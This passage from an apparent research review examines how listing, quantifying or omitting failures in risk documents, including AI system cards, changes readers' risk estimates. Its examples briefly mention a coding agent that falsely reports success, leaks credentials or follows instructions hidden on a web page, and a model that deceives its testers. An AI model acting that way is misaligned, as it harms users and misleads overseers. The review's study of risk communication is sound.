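| A list of words that included the typical example, then the general question | 55.1% |
| A list of words that included the unusual example, then the general question | 55.0% |

Naming an unusual example lowered the average by 11.6 points, with an error range of about 5 to 19 points. The last two rows show that the example had this effect only when it appeared in the question itself. Students who had just spent a minute memorising a list with "horses" in it answered the general question much as everyone else did. Having an example fresh in memory may therefore have little effect, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the availability explanation.

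The students might have taken "horses or some other types of pets" to mean an odd selection of pets. Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", in every version of the question. A bigger weakness is that the averages come from only seven questions, so they may depend on which examples the researchers chose.

The same thing can happen when people estimate time. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, students estimated how long they would take to format a dictionary entry. Those whose instructions mentioned two quick parts of the job, adding italics and boldface, gave lower estimates for the same job than those whose instructions gave no examples.

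These results are compatible with the experiments in which naming possibilities raised estimates. People thought a trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than without a guilty verdict, probably because many had forgotten about hung juries. The Stanford doctors also gave each diagnosis its own probability, whereas Sloman and colleagues put all the examples and the catch-all into a single entry. A system card with a separate figure for each failure is more like the doctors' list, and a sentence that begins "the agent may cause harm, for example by" is more like the question about pets.

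In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report conditions in which people's separate probability estimates for all the parts of an event totalled less than 100%. They attribute both these low totals and the more familiar totals above 100% to differences in the evidence people gather for each part.

### Similar and varied examples

The mix of examples matters too. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked Italians how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. Some participants read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" and others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". The researchers had matched the two sets so that neither was more typical or more likely as a destination.

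In three experiments with questions of this kind, people who read a list of varied examples gave estimates 5 or 6 percentage points higher on average than people who read a list of similar ones. In the pilot experiment, the average estimate for descriptions with no examples fell between the two. A list of similar examples might therefore lower an estimate and a varied list might raise it, but the researchers did not set out to compare either kind of list with no list.

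A fourth experiment used a lottery with 100 tickets. Participants imagined someone who had bought every ticket above number 50, and rated the chance that this person would win with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets". Other participants read the same question with tickets 57, 74 and 89. The chance is 50% in both cases, and it was clear which tickets counted, but the average rating on a six-point scale was 3.68 for the similar tickets and 3.98 for the varied ones.

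Hadjichristidis and colleagues could not explain why people gave higher estimates after reading varied examples. They suspected that such examples remind people of more parts of a category, and people who had read them did then list items from slightly more subcategories (2.99 on average, against 2.76). But this difference did not account for the higher estimates.

Readers might estimate a lower risk of "serious failures" from the invented coding agent if the examples are deleted files, deleted records and deleted backups than if they are deleted files, leaked passwords and false reports of success. The difference would probably be small, and nobody has tested it with AI failures.

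### When detail makes an event harder to grasp

Extra detail can lower an estimate even when the examples are typical. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that spelling out an event often made it seem less likely, especially when the details already came easily to mind. They concluded that detail makes a description harder to process, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. People seem to make a similar inference when they struggle to imagine a disease or to think of more reasons why a car won't start.

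A more detailed description can raise readers' risk estimates by reminding them of failures they had overlooked, but it can also lower them by being harder to take in. An engineer who uses coding agents every day already knows that "damages files" includes deleting, overwriting and corrupting them. Spelling this out only gives the engineer a longer phrase to read, so their estimate might fall. A beginner who had thought only of deletion might raise their estimate after reading the list.

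This could also help explain why Sloman and colleagues found no effect from typical examples. A small increase from the reminder and a small decrease from the extra words could cancel out. However, an average of zero is equally consistent with typical examples having neither effect.

### Small numbers beside each cause

Many technical reports give a probability for each cause of failure. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that these probabilities can make the overall outcome seem less likely, even to people who have just read the correct total. In one experiment, 376 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single type of flea was responsible, another read the names of seven types, and a third read the seven names with a percentage for each, such as 8%, that added up to 58%.

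People answered on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

| What people read besides the 58% total | Infection | Headache |
|---|---|---|
| One cause | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Several causes, in words | 61.1 | 65.8 |
| Several causes, each with its own percentage | 47.9 | 53.9 |

Listing the causes in words raised the ratings, as support theory predicts, but listing them with a percentage for each lowered the ratings. In another experiment, one group read that a drug gave 70% of people a headache through one protein. A second group read about the same 70% and a further 0.001% through another protein, yet rated a headache less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5 in the first group.

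Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that small percentages make people think of reasons why the outcome won't happen. In the headache experiment, they asked participants to write down their thoughts. Such reasons made up 16% of the thoughts among people who saw a percentage for each cause and 10% among people who saw one cause. But 77% of all participants wrote down no such reasons.

A simpler explanation is that some people misunderstood the numbers. In 2024, other researchers reanalysed the original data and found that in most of the experiments, most people answered close to the correct total, while a small group answered far below it. They then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven percentages instead of adding them. Among people whose explanations mentioned the 58%, ratings did not clearly differ between those who had read about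 one flea and those who had read about seven.

A few such mistakes are enough to produce the original result. The seven percentages average 8.3% (58 ÷ 7). If 17% of readers had answered 8.3% and the rest 56.2%, the overall average would have been 48.1%, close to the 47.9% that Karmarkar and Kupor found. So the typical reader may not have changed their estimate at all, while about one in six was badly wrong.

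Misunderstanding explains only part of the effect. When people first practised adding up percentages in a similar problem, the gap in the flea experiment disappeared. But in an experiment with only two causes, of 46% and 40%, the same practice only reduced the gap from 0.85 to 0.37 standard deviations. People who had just been shown how to add the numbers still rated the outcome less likely than people who saw only the total of 86%.

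The percentages also affected decisions, but only slightly. Karmarkar and Kupor told people that a shortage of vitamin B12 harmed the immune system, then offered to tell them where to buy the vitamin. Among people who had read a single figure of 96%, 50.5% accepted, compared with 43.5% of those who had read 21 smaller percentages. When asked how much they would buy of a spice that prevented the flea infection, people given a percentage for each flea chose 6.9 grams on average, compared with 7.6 grams for the others.

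These results complicate Slovic and colleagues' conjecture that the nuclear waste engineer's long list would alarm the audience. If the engineer gave a probability for each of the ten routes, a listener who averaged the probabilities instead of adding them would underestimate the total tenfold and be wrongly reassured.

Most of Karmarkar and Kupor's outcomes had a total probability above 50%, so the effect may differ for rare disasters. Numbers can also correct people's impressions of vague words. In a survey of 196 people, adding numbers to verbal descriptions of drug side effects lowered the perceived risk of rare ones and raised that of common ones. Readers of AI risk reports can't average ratings such as "very low" as easily as percentages, but a page of them might still make the total risk seem very low.

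### Minor side effects beside serious ones

In the United States, drug advertisements list minor side effects along with serious ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, tested whether including the minor ones makes a drug's side effects seem less severe overall. They had 804 Americans listen to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects as less serious and less harmful than those who heard the shorter one.

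Sivanathan and Kakkar found the same pattern with other drugs and formats. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher means more severe.

| Drug and format | Serious side effects only | Serious and minor side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify, one-page summary | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta, text of an advertisement | 5.47 | 5.13 |
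| Xylopinol (an invented drug), short description | 5.85 | 5.52 |

The effect was small but consistent, averaging 0.285 standard deviations with one further experiment included. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication, so the evidence for this effect comes from one pair of researchers.

The ratings measure perceived severity, not probability. Sivanathan and Kakkar asked how serious or harmful the side effects were, how large the "overall risk factor" was and, in one experiment, how safe the drug would be to take. They did not ask how likely a patient was to have a side effect. Zikmund-Fisher's (2017) commentary, *More risks can feel less risky*, describes the drugs with longer lists as seeming "less risky", which could mean either less harmful or less likely to cause harm.

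Some of the lower ratings may not be mistakes. If someone takes "how serious are the side effects?" to mean how serious they are on average, adding dry mouth to a list that includes suicidal thoughts should lower the answer. Lower ratings of overall risk are harder to justify, because an extra side effect can't make a drug safer. Yet people rated Abilify's overall risk at 5.23 when the list included the minor side effects and 5.60 when it didn't.

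Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why a longer list can make risks seem smaller. People who heard the whole Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of its serious side effects than those who heard the shorter one, 3.2 against 2.8. But *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info* (Mezher, 2017) describes a study by US Food and Drug Administration officials suggesting that television advertisements may improve recall if they give only the serious and actionable risks, with a notice that there are others. A list can evidently change how well people remember risks without changing their judgment of those risks in the same direction.

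Psychologists call the reduction in perceived severity "dilution", and they first studied it in other kinds of judgment. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes the general finding that adding weak evidence to very strong evidence can make people less confident in a conclusion. This form of dilution does concern belief, so a reader who sees strong evidence that a model deceived its testers, followed by several doubtful anecdotes, could end up less convinced than if the report had left the anecdotes out.

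But dilution doesn't always happen. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* reports an experiment in which adding a weak claim to two strong ones did not make a message less persuasive, whether the message was positive or negative. This is weak evidence against the drug results, because one group had only 44 people, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.285 standard deviations.

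It is also unclear whether dilution makes people want a drug more. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. Sivanathan and Kakkar say that dilution increases a drug's appeal, but they found only an indirect link, in which the longer list lowered perceived severity and people who perceived less severity liked the drug more. A longer list could likewise make an AI model's failures seem milder to readers without making them more willing to use the model.

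### Adding or averaging?

Several of these results make sense if people sometimes average the items on a list when they should add them. Suppose someone has n items in mind with an average strength of m, and an author names another item with strength x. The two ways of combining them give different results:

change when adding = x

change when averaging = (x − m) ÷ (n + 1)

Another item on a list lowers people's overall judgment when they average the strengths of the items and the new one is weaker than those they already had in mind. It can't do so when they sum the strengths. Strength can mean the probability of a disease or the severity of a side effect. Examples of weaker items are cirrhosis, which is a less common cause of death than cancer, a probability of 8% compared with 58%, and a dry mouth, which is less serious than liver damage. A typical example is about as strong as the average,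 so it changes little.

People don't give every item equal weight, though. They rated the four serious side effects of an invented drug, Xylopinol, at 5.85 when they saw no others, and the full list at 5.52 when it also included headaches and a dry mouth. If they would have rated those two minor side effects at 2, an equal average of all six would be 4.57, so the minor ones counted for much less than the serious ones. When Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the serious ones in large, bold red type, the rating returned to 5.84, which suggests that grouping failures by severity might also help.

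Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggested that people add when they think about how often something happens and average when they judge by resemblance. They cite an experiment about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman. People thought she was more likely to be a journalist than "a journalist or a realtor", which cannot be true because the second description includes every journalist. People did not make this mistake about a randomly selected American, probably because they thought about how many Americans have each job.

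If this is right, readers who ask how many tasks in 10,000 will fail should be less prone to averaging than readers who ask whether a model seems like the kind to delete data. But in the flea experiment, some people averaged frequencies too. Averaging also doesn't explain why varied examples lead to higher estimates than similar ones of equal strength, or why extra words can make a familiar event seem less likely.

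### Two lists for the coding agent

The developer of the invented coding agent could describe the same 200 serious failures in 10,000 tasks with either of these lists:

- **Common failures:** the agent may delete data, leak credentials, falsely report success or fail seriously in some other way.
- **Exotic failures:** the agent may cancel the company's web address, switch off a building's heating, send invoices to a competitor or fail seriously in some other way.

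Suppose a reader who knows coding agents well would estimate 150 failures in 10,000 tasks without any examples. The common list contains only failures this reader already has in mind, so the estimate should stay near 150, or fall slightly because of the extra words. The exotic list should lower the estimate. If the estimate fell by the same proportion as the students' estimates did when the question named an unusual pet (from 56.2% to 44.6%), it would be about 119.

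Next, suppose the developer adds a figure to each entry but doesn't give the total. If one reader in six averages the figures, as the flea experiment suggests, and the others add them correctly, the results would be as follows:

| | Common list | Exotic list |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from words alone | 150 | 119 |
| Failures for each entry in 10,000 tasks | 70, 50, 40 and 40 | 2, 2, 2 and 194 |
| Estimate from readers who add | 200 | 200 |
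| Estimate from readers who average | 50 | 50 |
| Average estimate with figures | 175 | 175 |

The figures bring the average estimate closer to the truth for both lists, even though some readers misuse them. Readers who average the figures get the same answer from either list because the answer depends only on the total and the number of entries. If the developer split the 200 failures into ten entries, these readers would estimate 20.

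A beginner who had never considered leaked credentials or false reports would probably raise their estimate after reading the list of common failures. An unusual failure could also raise it if it seems likely once mentioned. For example, few people may think of unauthorised purchases when imagining how a coding agent could fail, but anyone who has given an agent a company credit card will find them easy to believe.

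A list can also grow by including minor failures. Suppose the agent also leaves messy code in 600 other tasks, and readers rate messy code at 2 out of 7 for severity and the serious failures at 6. The chance of any failure rises from 2% to 8%, the average severity of a failure falls from 6 to 3, and the chance of a serious failure stays at 2%. A researcher who asked readers only how "risky" the agent seemed could record an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on which of these three figures the readers had in mind.

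## Do readers treat silence as a warning?

Readers can also draw conclusions from what a developer leaves out. When a system card doesn't mention a failure, the developer may never have considered it, may have considered it but not tested for it, may have tested for it and found nothing, or may have found it and withheld it. Readers' risk estimates should be very different in these four cases, but they can't tell from the card which one applies.

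### What a gap should tell a reader

Suppose readers of a new coding agent's system card want to know whether the agent would obey instructions that a stranger has hidden on a web page and send out its user's passwords. Before opening the card, they think there is a 20% chance that the agent has this flaw. A test for the flaw finds it 70% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm.

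Of 1,000 such agents, 200 would have the flaw. If developers tested them all, they would find it in 140 and miss it in 60, and the 800 sound agents would also pass. An agent that passes therefore has a 60 in 860 chance of having the flaw, or about 7%. If developers kept quiet about half of the flaws they found, another 70 flawed agents would have cards that didn't mention the flaw. An agent with such a card would then have a 130 in 930 chance of having it, or about 14%.

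| What the developer did | Chance that the agent has the flaw |
|---|---|
| Never considered the flaw | 20% |
| Considered it but didn't test | 20% |
| Tested and found nothing | 7% |
| Tested, and withholds half of what it finds | 14% |
| Found the flaw and withheld it | 100% |

The first two rows are the same only if the developer's reasons for not testing had nothing to do with the flaw. A developer might skip the test because the agent can't open web pages, in which case the chance of the flaw is well below 20%. A developer who never considered the flaw probably hasn't protected the agent against it, so the chance may be above 20%.

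One formula covers every row except the last:

chance after silence = p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

Here p is the chance, before reading the report, that the agent has the flaw, and q is the chance that the developer would have reported the flaw if the agent had it. If the developer doesn't test for the flaw, q is 0. If it tests and reports everything it finds, q is 0.7, and if it tests but withholds half of what it finds, q is 0.35.

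Under this formula, silence can lower an estimate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, because the developer of a sound agent never has anything to report. Silence becomes a warning when readers expect developers to announce clean results. Suppose developers test 900 of the 1,000 agents, publish every clean result and withhold half of the flaws they find. The agents with nothing on their cards are then the 100 untested ones, 20 of them flawed, and 63 whose developers found the flaw and hid it. Of these 163 agents, 83 are flawed, or 51%. If developers tested only 500 agents, the figure would be 25%.

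A reader therefore needs to know how often developers test for a flaw and whether they publish clean results, but few readers of system cards know either.

In two experiments, Gentner and Collins found that people treated someone's ignorance of a claim as evidence that it was false, especially when the claim was important and the person unaware of it was an expert. This inference is sensible when the expert would have known and would have spoken up. A reader who applies it to a developer's system card may be right that the developer would know about a serious failure, but wrong that the developer would report it.

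### What a clean test rules out

Testers often know how many times they ran a test but not how good it is at finding a flaw. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a simple rule for this situation. If a complication has not happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ n. For a coding agent that has completed 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

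The rule works because a long run of successes is unlikely if failures are common. If the agent failed in 1% of trials, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Lower failure rates would produce such a run more often, so the trials can't rule them out. The agent in the earlier examples made unauthorised purchases on 24 tasks in 10,000, so a tester who gave it 300 tasks would have had a 49% chance of seeing none.

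The 1% is an upper limit, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who cautiously use such limits as estimates may get misleading results in later calculations. Suppose testers look for eight different failures, with 300 trials for each, and find none. A reader who added up the eight limits would put the total risk at 8%. But if each failure had a 1% chance, the probability of 2,400 clean trials would be about 1 in 30 billion. The 95% upper limit for the total risk is still about 1%.

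The paper recommends combining the trials with whatever else is known about the event. This matters because the trials alone don't determine a single estimate. After 300 trials without a failure, two standard ways of representing a complete lack of prior knowledge give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. An engineer who knows that similar agents fail in 0.5% of trials has a better starting point than either.

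The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and red-team attempts are rarely either. Testers might make 300 attempts by trying 30 variations on each of ten ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 1%.

Red-teamers also choose attempts they expect to work, so their attempts don't represent ordinary use. A clean result may therefore be more reassuring about ordinary use than the rule suggests, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can keep trying and may have ideas the testers didn't. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 74% chance of failing in all of 300 independent tries, but an attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

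### The argument that silence can't last

An argument from economics implies that withholding bad results would not help developers if readers were sceptical enough. Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, explain it with a student who shows an employer grades of A, A and B but hides a fourth. A student whose fourth grade was an A would have shown it, so the employer rules out an A. The best remaining possibility is a B, so a student with a B would also show it, to avoid being mistaken for someone with a C. The same reasoning rules out C and D. The employer concludes that the hidden grade is an F, and every student with a better grade has a reason to reveal it. Economists call this process unravelling.

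The same thing would happen with AI developers. Suppose five developers test their agents and find failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If all five stay silent, readers will assume the average, 3%, for each. The two developers with lower rates gain by publishing. Readers then assume 4% for the remaining three, so the developer with 3% publishes too. The average for the last two is 4.5%, which gives the developer with 4% a reason to publish. Only the developer with 5% is left, and readers can infer its rate even if it stays silent.

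Sah and Read list the conditions this argument needs. The author must have the information and be unable to lie about it, and revealing it must have no downside. Readers must agree on what counts as a good result and know how bad the hidden one could be. Everyone must also know that these conditions hold. AI reports don't meet several of them. A developer who hasn't run a test has no result to reveal. Describing an attack may help criminals or competitors. Readers also can't know the range of results for a failure they have never heard of.

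Even rational readers can't force full disclosure if some developers have innocent reasons for silence. Suppose five more developers never tested their agents, and their failure rates also average 3%. If readers can't tell them from the developers with something to hide, unravelling stops early. The developers with rates of 1%, 2% and 3% publish, while those with 4% and 5% stay silent. Readers who see no result should then assume about 3.4%, the average for those two and the five who never tested, so the developer with 5% looks safer than it would if everyone had tested.

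### Experiments on withheld information

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in a simple game. One player had private information and could reveal it to another player or say nothing. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure was far from complete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the other players to respond, and their expectations were right on average.

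Many of the players receiving information were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they had misjudged the hidden information and weren't just choosing carelessly. Sah and Read describe an older experiment in which people bidding for assets assumed the worst about undisclosed quality only after several rounds.

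Readers of AI reports get little feedback about what was left out. A failure that a developer omitted may become known months later, or never, and few readers will then check whether the system card mentioned it. Cinema audiences seem to have a similar problem. Film studios often withhold films from reviewers when they expect bad reviews, and according to research that Sah and Read cite, these films at first attract more people than they would have with a poor review.

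Sah and Read ran six experiments about doctors. In the first, 493 people learned that every doctor in a city had five patient ratings out of 100, with averages between 78 and 85. They saw four of one doctor's ratings and guessed the fifth. When the researchers said they had removed it at random, the average guess was 77.0. When they said the doctor "did not provide" it, the average was 75.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they said the doctor "refused to provide" it, the average fell to 70.4, still far above the lowest possible rating.

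Sah and Read used a second experiment with 1,104 people to work out how high a doctor's trustworthiness rating had to be before revealing it would attract more patients than hiding it. Ratings in the region ran from 51 to 99. If people had assumed that a hidden rating was 51, any doctor with a higher rating would have gained by revealing it.

| How the profile dealt with the hidden rating | Rating above which revealing it attracted more patients |
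|---|---|
| Left out the whole row | 87 |
| Showed the row with a blank space | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

A system card that doesn't mention a failure is most like the first row, in which patients couldn't see which rating was missing. A visible redaction is more like the third row. If readers reacted to AI developers as these patients reacted to doctors, a developer with a mediocre result would do best to leave out the test, and a visible gap would reduce that advantage. But people may be more suspicious of a company than of a doctor, and the experiment measured how likely patients were to choose the doctor rather than how likely they thought harm was.

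People became somewhat more suspicious when they thought about why information was missing. Sah and Read asked 709 people why a doctor's star rating was missing. Most (86%) suggested that the doctor had left it out on purpose, but only one person concluded that it was probably the lowest possible rating.

That may have been good judgment. In another of the experiments, 310 people played doctors and decided what to reveal. Of those with a trustworthiness score of 50, 28% revealed it, compared with 54% of those with a score of 70 and 88% of those with a score of 80. If a third of doctors had each score, the hidden scores would average about 60, so a patient would be too harsh in assuming that every silent doctor had a 50 but too generous in assuming 67, the average for all doctors.

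Most of these participants playing doctors published trustworthiness scores that looked good and hid scores that looked bad. Only 9% of their explanations for showing or hiding a score mentioned what patients might conclude from a missing one. A smaller experiment with 56 physicians and other health professionals found the same pattern, with 15% revealing a score of 50 and 80% revealing a score of 80. In Jin and colleagues' game, by contrast, players seemed to adapt to their audience. Whether or not authors adapt in this way, readers should treat silence as mildly bad news when the author is likely to have the result.

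### Failing to notice the gap

Readers have to notice a gap before they can be suspicious of it. Psychologists use the term omission neglect for a failure to notice relevant missing information or to allow for it. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated a camera after reading either a few or many good things about it. Those who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras liked it as much, and were as confident, after reading a few as after reading many.

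Sanbonmatsu and colleagues suspected that people judge what matters by what they have been told, so they had 171 undergraduates read four comments about a bicycle. Half read about one set of features, such as frame and comfort, and the others read about a different set, such as weight and warranty. The students then listed the features they thought mattered most in any bicycle. The table shows how many they named on average from the set they had read about and from the other set.

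| Knowledge of bicycles | Features they had read about | Features they hadn't read about |
|---|---|---|
| Low (91 students) | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate (62 students) | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High (18 students) | 2.22 | 1.78 |

Students with little knowledge of bicycles named more than twice as many features they had just read about as features the text left out. The most knowledgeable students showed no clear preference, though there were only 18 of them. The effect was about as strong whether the comments were favourable, neutral or critical, so people also overlook gaps in text that isn't advertising. A reader of a system card that covers deleted data and leaked credentials might likewise decide that these are the failures that matter in a coding agent.

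In another experiment, 98 business students read about three good features of a car and divided 100% among the features that affect their opinion of a car. Some had a list of nine features, and others had only the three they had read about. Both lists ended with "all other attributes". Students with the full list gave the three features 34.7% of the weight and everything else 65.3%. Students with the short list gave the three features 80.8% and everything else only 19.2%. People similarly gave too little to "all other problems" on a pruned fault tree.

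The short list also made the car seem better. Students who used it rated the car 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, while those who used the full list rated it 0.31. All of them had read the same description, so the full list probably made them realise how little they knew.

These students rated how good a car was, so their ratings could be too high or too low. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that people who overlook missing information form opinions that are too extreme in whichever direction the available evidence points. A system card that mostly reports good test results could therefore make an agent seem too safe, and a red-team report that describes only successful attacks could make the same agent seem too dangerous.

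### What makes readers notice

Expertise helps readers notice missing information, as it did with bicycles, probably because experts have their own mental checklist. Comparison can help too. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 83 students rate a car described by three good features. Those who saw it alone gave it 1.29 on a scale from −4 to +4, and those who also read about a second car, with six other good features, gave it 0.66. The second description may have reminded students of what they didn't know about the first car, or the first car may have looked worse beside a better one. The students' lists of important features support the first explanation, because students favoured the first car's features only when they saw that car alone.

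Sah and Read found that letting readers compare profiles wasn't enough to make them treat silence as a warning. They let 117 students go back and forth between the profiles of four doctors, one of whom had low trustworthiness and a strong conflict of interest. Students put their likelihood of choosing that doctor at 70 out of 100 when the profile left out both facts, compared with 45 when it showed them. Leaving a blank space for the missing facts lowered the figure only to 67, but the words "declined to disclose" lowered it to 48, close to the score with full disclosure. With about 29 students in each group, however, the true gap between "declined to disclose" and full disclosure could easily be 10 points.

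Direct prompts have also had mixed results. In earlier research by Kardes and colleagues, people gave more moderate opinions of a product if they first estimated the missing information. Sah and Read tried a similar prompt with 1,104 people and found no clear effect on how likely they were to choose the doctor. Asking why the information was missing lowered the likelihood of choosing a doctor who "did not provide" a rating from 42 to 36, but made no clear difference when the doctor had "declined", perhaps because that word had already made people suspicious.

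A reader's state of mind may also matter. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people noticed more missing information when they thought concretely than when they thought abstractly. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) reports that a good mood made people more cautious about a pen with an incomplete description, lowering their intention to buy it by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. That experiment had only 39 students.

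*What you see* considers whether some people misjudge selected evidence because they never ask themselves what they haven't seen. In an earlier version of that research, Enke found that a simple nudge to think about how the evidence had been selected corrected most people's mistakes, but showing them that more rational participants had reached a different conclusion did not. If the same is true of AI reports, readers who learn only that an outside reviewer was more worried than the developer may not realize that something was missing. METR became more worried about Anthropic's monitoring after seeing the withheld examples themselves.

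## Has the effect been measured with AI documents?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes failures from an AI evaluation report and then asks readers how likely the system is to fail. The closest studies gave people risk cards, disclaimers, sample predictions or redesigned model cards. Most measured trust, preferences or the quality of people's reasoning, all of which can change without changing the failure rate readers expect.

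### Risk cards for health chatbots

In the largest of these experiments, Zhou and colleagues studied how far 500 American adults trusted chatbots for health information. A group of 384 read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, explained it briefly, and showed an example of a chatbot's reply to a health question, with an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. These participants rated how important each risk was and reported whether they had already known about it. The other 116 instead saw some sample conversations with only the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" below them.

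Everyone read the same five conversations, with replies from ChatGPT, and then responded to 11 statements such as "I can always rely on them in a tough health situation". Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the card reader would be less trusting about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the cards had no effect.

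We can't tell how much of this difference came from the list of risks, because the comparison group skipped the exercise. The card readers also saw faulty replies and spent time thinking about what could go wrong. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to become less trusting, although the researchers had described the study as being about general attitudes. A comparison group that read equally long cards about something harmless, such as a chatbot's settings, would have made the cause clearer.

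Comparisons among the card readers avoid this problem. Some read cards about general social and ethical risks of language models, and others read cards about public health risks, though the examples in both sets came from health conversations. Trust in chatbots was a further 0.26 standard deviations lower among readers of the health cards. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of risks on an AI document affects readers. However, the result concerns trust rather than risk estimates, and the health risks may simply have been more serious.

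Some participants also read cards that explained why language models have these problems, for example because they generate text from probabilities. These explanations lowered trust by about 0.21 standard deviations, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.41. The result is compatible with the car experiment, in which extra detail had little effect, but also with an effect as large as that of the health cards.

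The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 among card readers and 3.97 in the comparison group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Compared with the disclaimer group, card readers were less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but not for companionship. We therefore can't infer from a single trust score which failures people expected.

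Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall in trust as a correction. In the comparison group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought such people closer to those who knew more. But the knowledge test had only two questions, and this was one of ten exploratory comparisons. A common adjustment for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005, and the p-value for trust was 0.033.

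The bigger difficulty is that knowledgeable people's trust doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong, so the fall in trust could be a correction or an overreaction. Zhou and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm, which would make it hard to tell whether readers corrected or overreacted.

Participants' comments suggest that the examples affected them differently. One said that some replies had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Another dismissed the examples: "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." That criticism was fair, because the researchers had chosen or adapted the examples to illustrate risks. A third participant inferred that "it's collecting data unknowingly" from an example in which the chatbot referred to the user's age, so a list can evidently lead readers to infer failures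 that its author did not mean to include.

### Warnings about a skin-cancer detector

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer to measuring an expected failure rate. They asked 418 people in Britain to assess 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Each prediction came with a photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, both from 0 to 100. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy across all 15 cases could earn a £1.50 bonus.

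Before they started, participants read one of five introductions:

| Introduction | Examples and warnings |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two predictions in which the AI was confident |
| Negative examples | Two predictions in which the AI was not confident |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitation notice | The same as full disclosure, with a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction |

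People gave similar ratings whether they saw positive or negative examples. But the "negative" examples were uncertain predictions, not mistakes, so this result doesn't show that examples of failure have no effect. Everyone had also read how accurate the system was overall, so they had less need to infer it from examples.

The limitation notice is more like an extra entry on a list of failures. People who read it gave different accuracy estimates from people who saw no examples, but not consistently. When Ventura and colleagues compared the estimates with six measures of the AI's actual performance, the two groups differed on four. For trust in each prediction, they differed on three. They also differed on a general trust questionnaire at the end, but not after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, such as how readily they already trusted AI.

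The fairest test of the notice compares it with full disclosure, because those two introductions were otherwise the same. Ventura and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups, but with roughly 84 people in each, they could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

Which predictions people saw seems to have mattered more than the introduction. The researchers divided 75 predictions into five sets of 15, and each participant saw one set. The set accounted for 6.8% of the variation in accuracy estimates, and the introduction for a further 5.0%. The difference was much larger for how far each estimate was from the AI's actual performance, where the set accounted for 33.1% of the variation and the introduction for 3.1%.

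The wider gap probably exaggerates how much people reacted to the cases, because most of the performance measures varied from set to set. Suppose everyone estimated 72%, the real average, and the AI was right on 60% of one set and 80% of another. The same estimate would be 12 points off for one set and 8 points off for the other. The figures of 6.8% and 5.0% are a better guide to what influenced people, and they are not very different.

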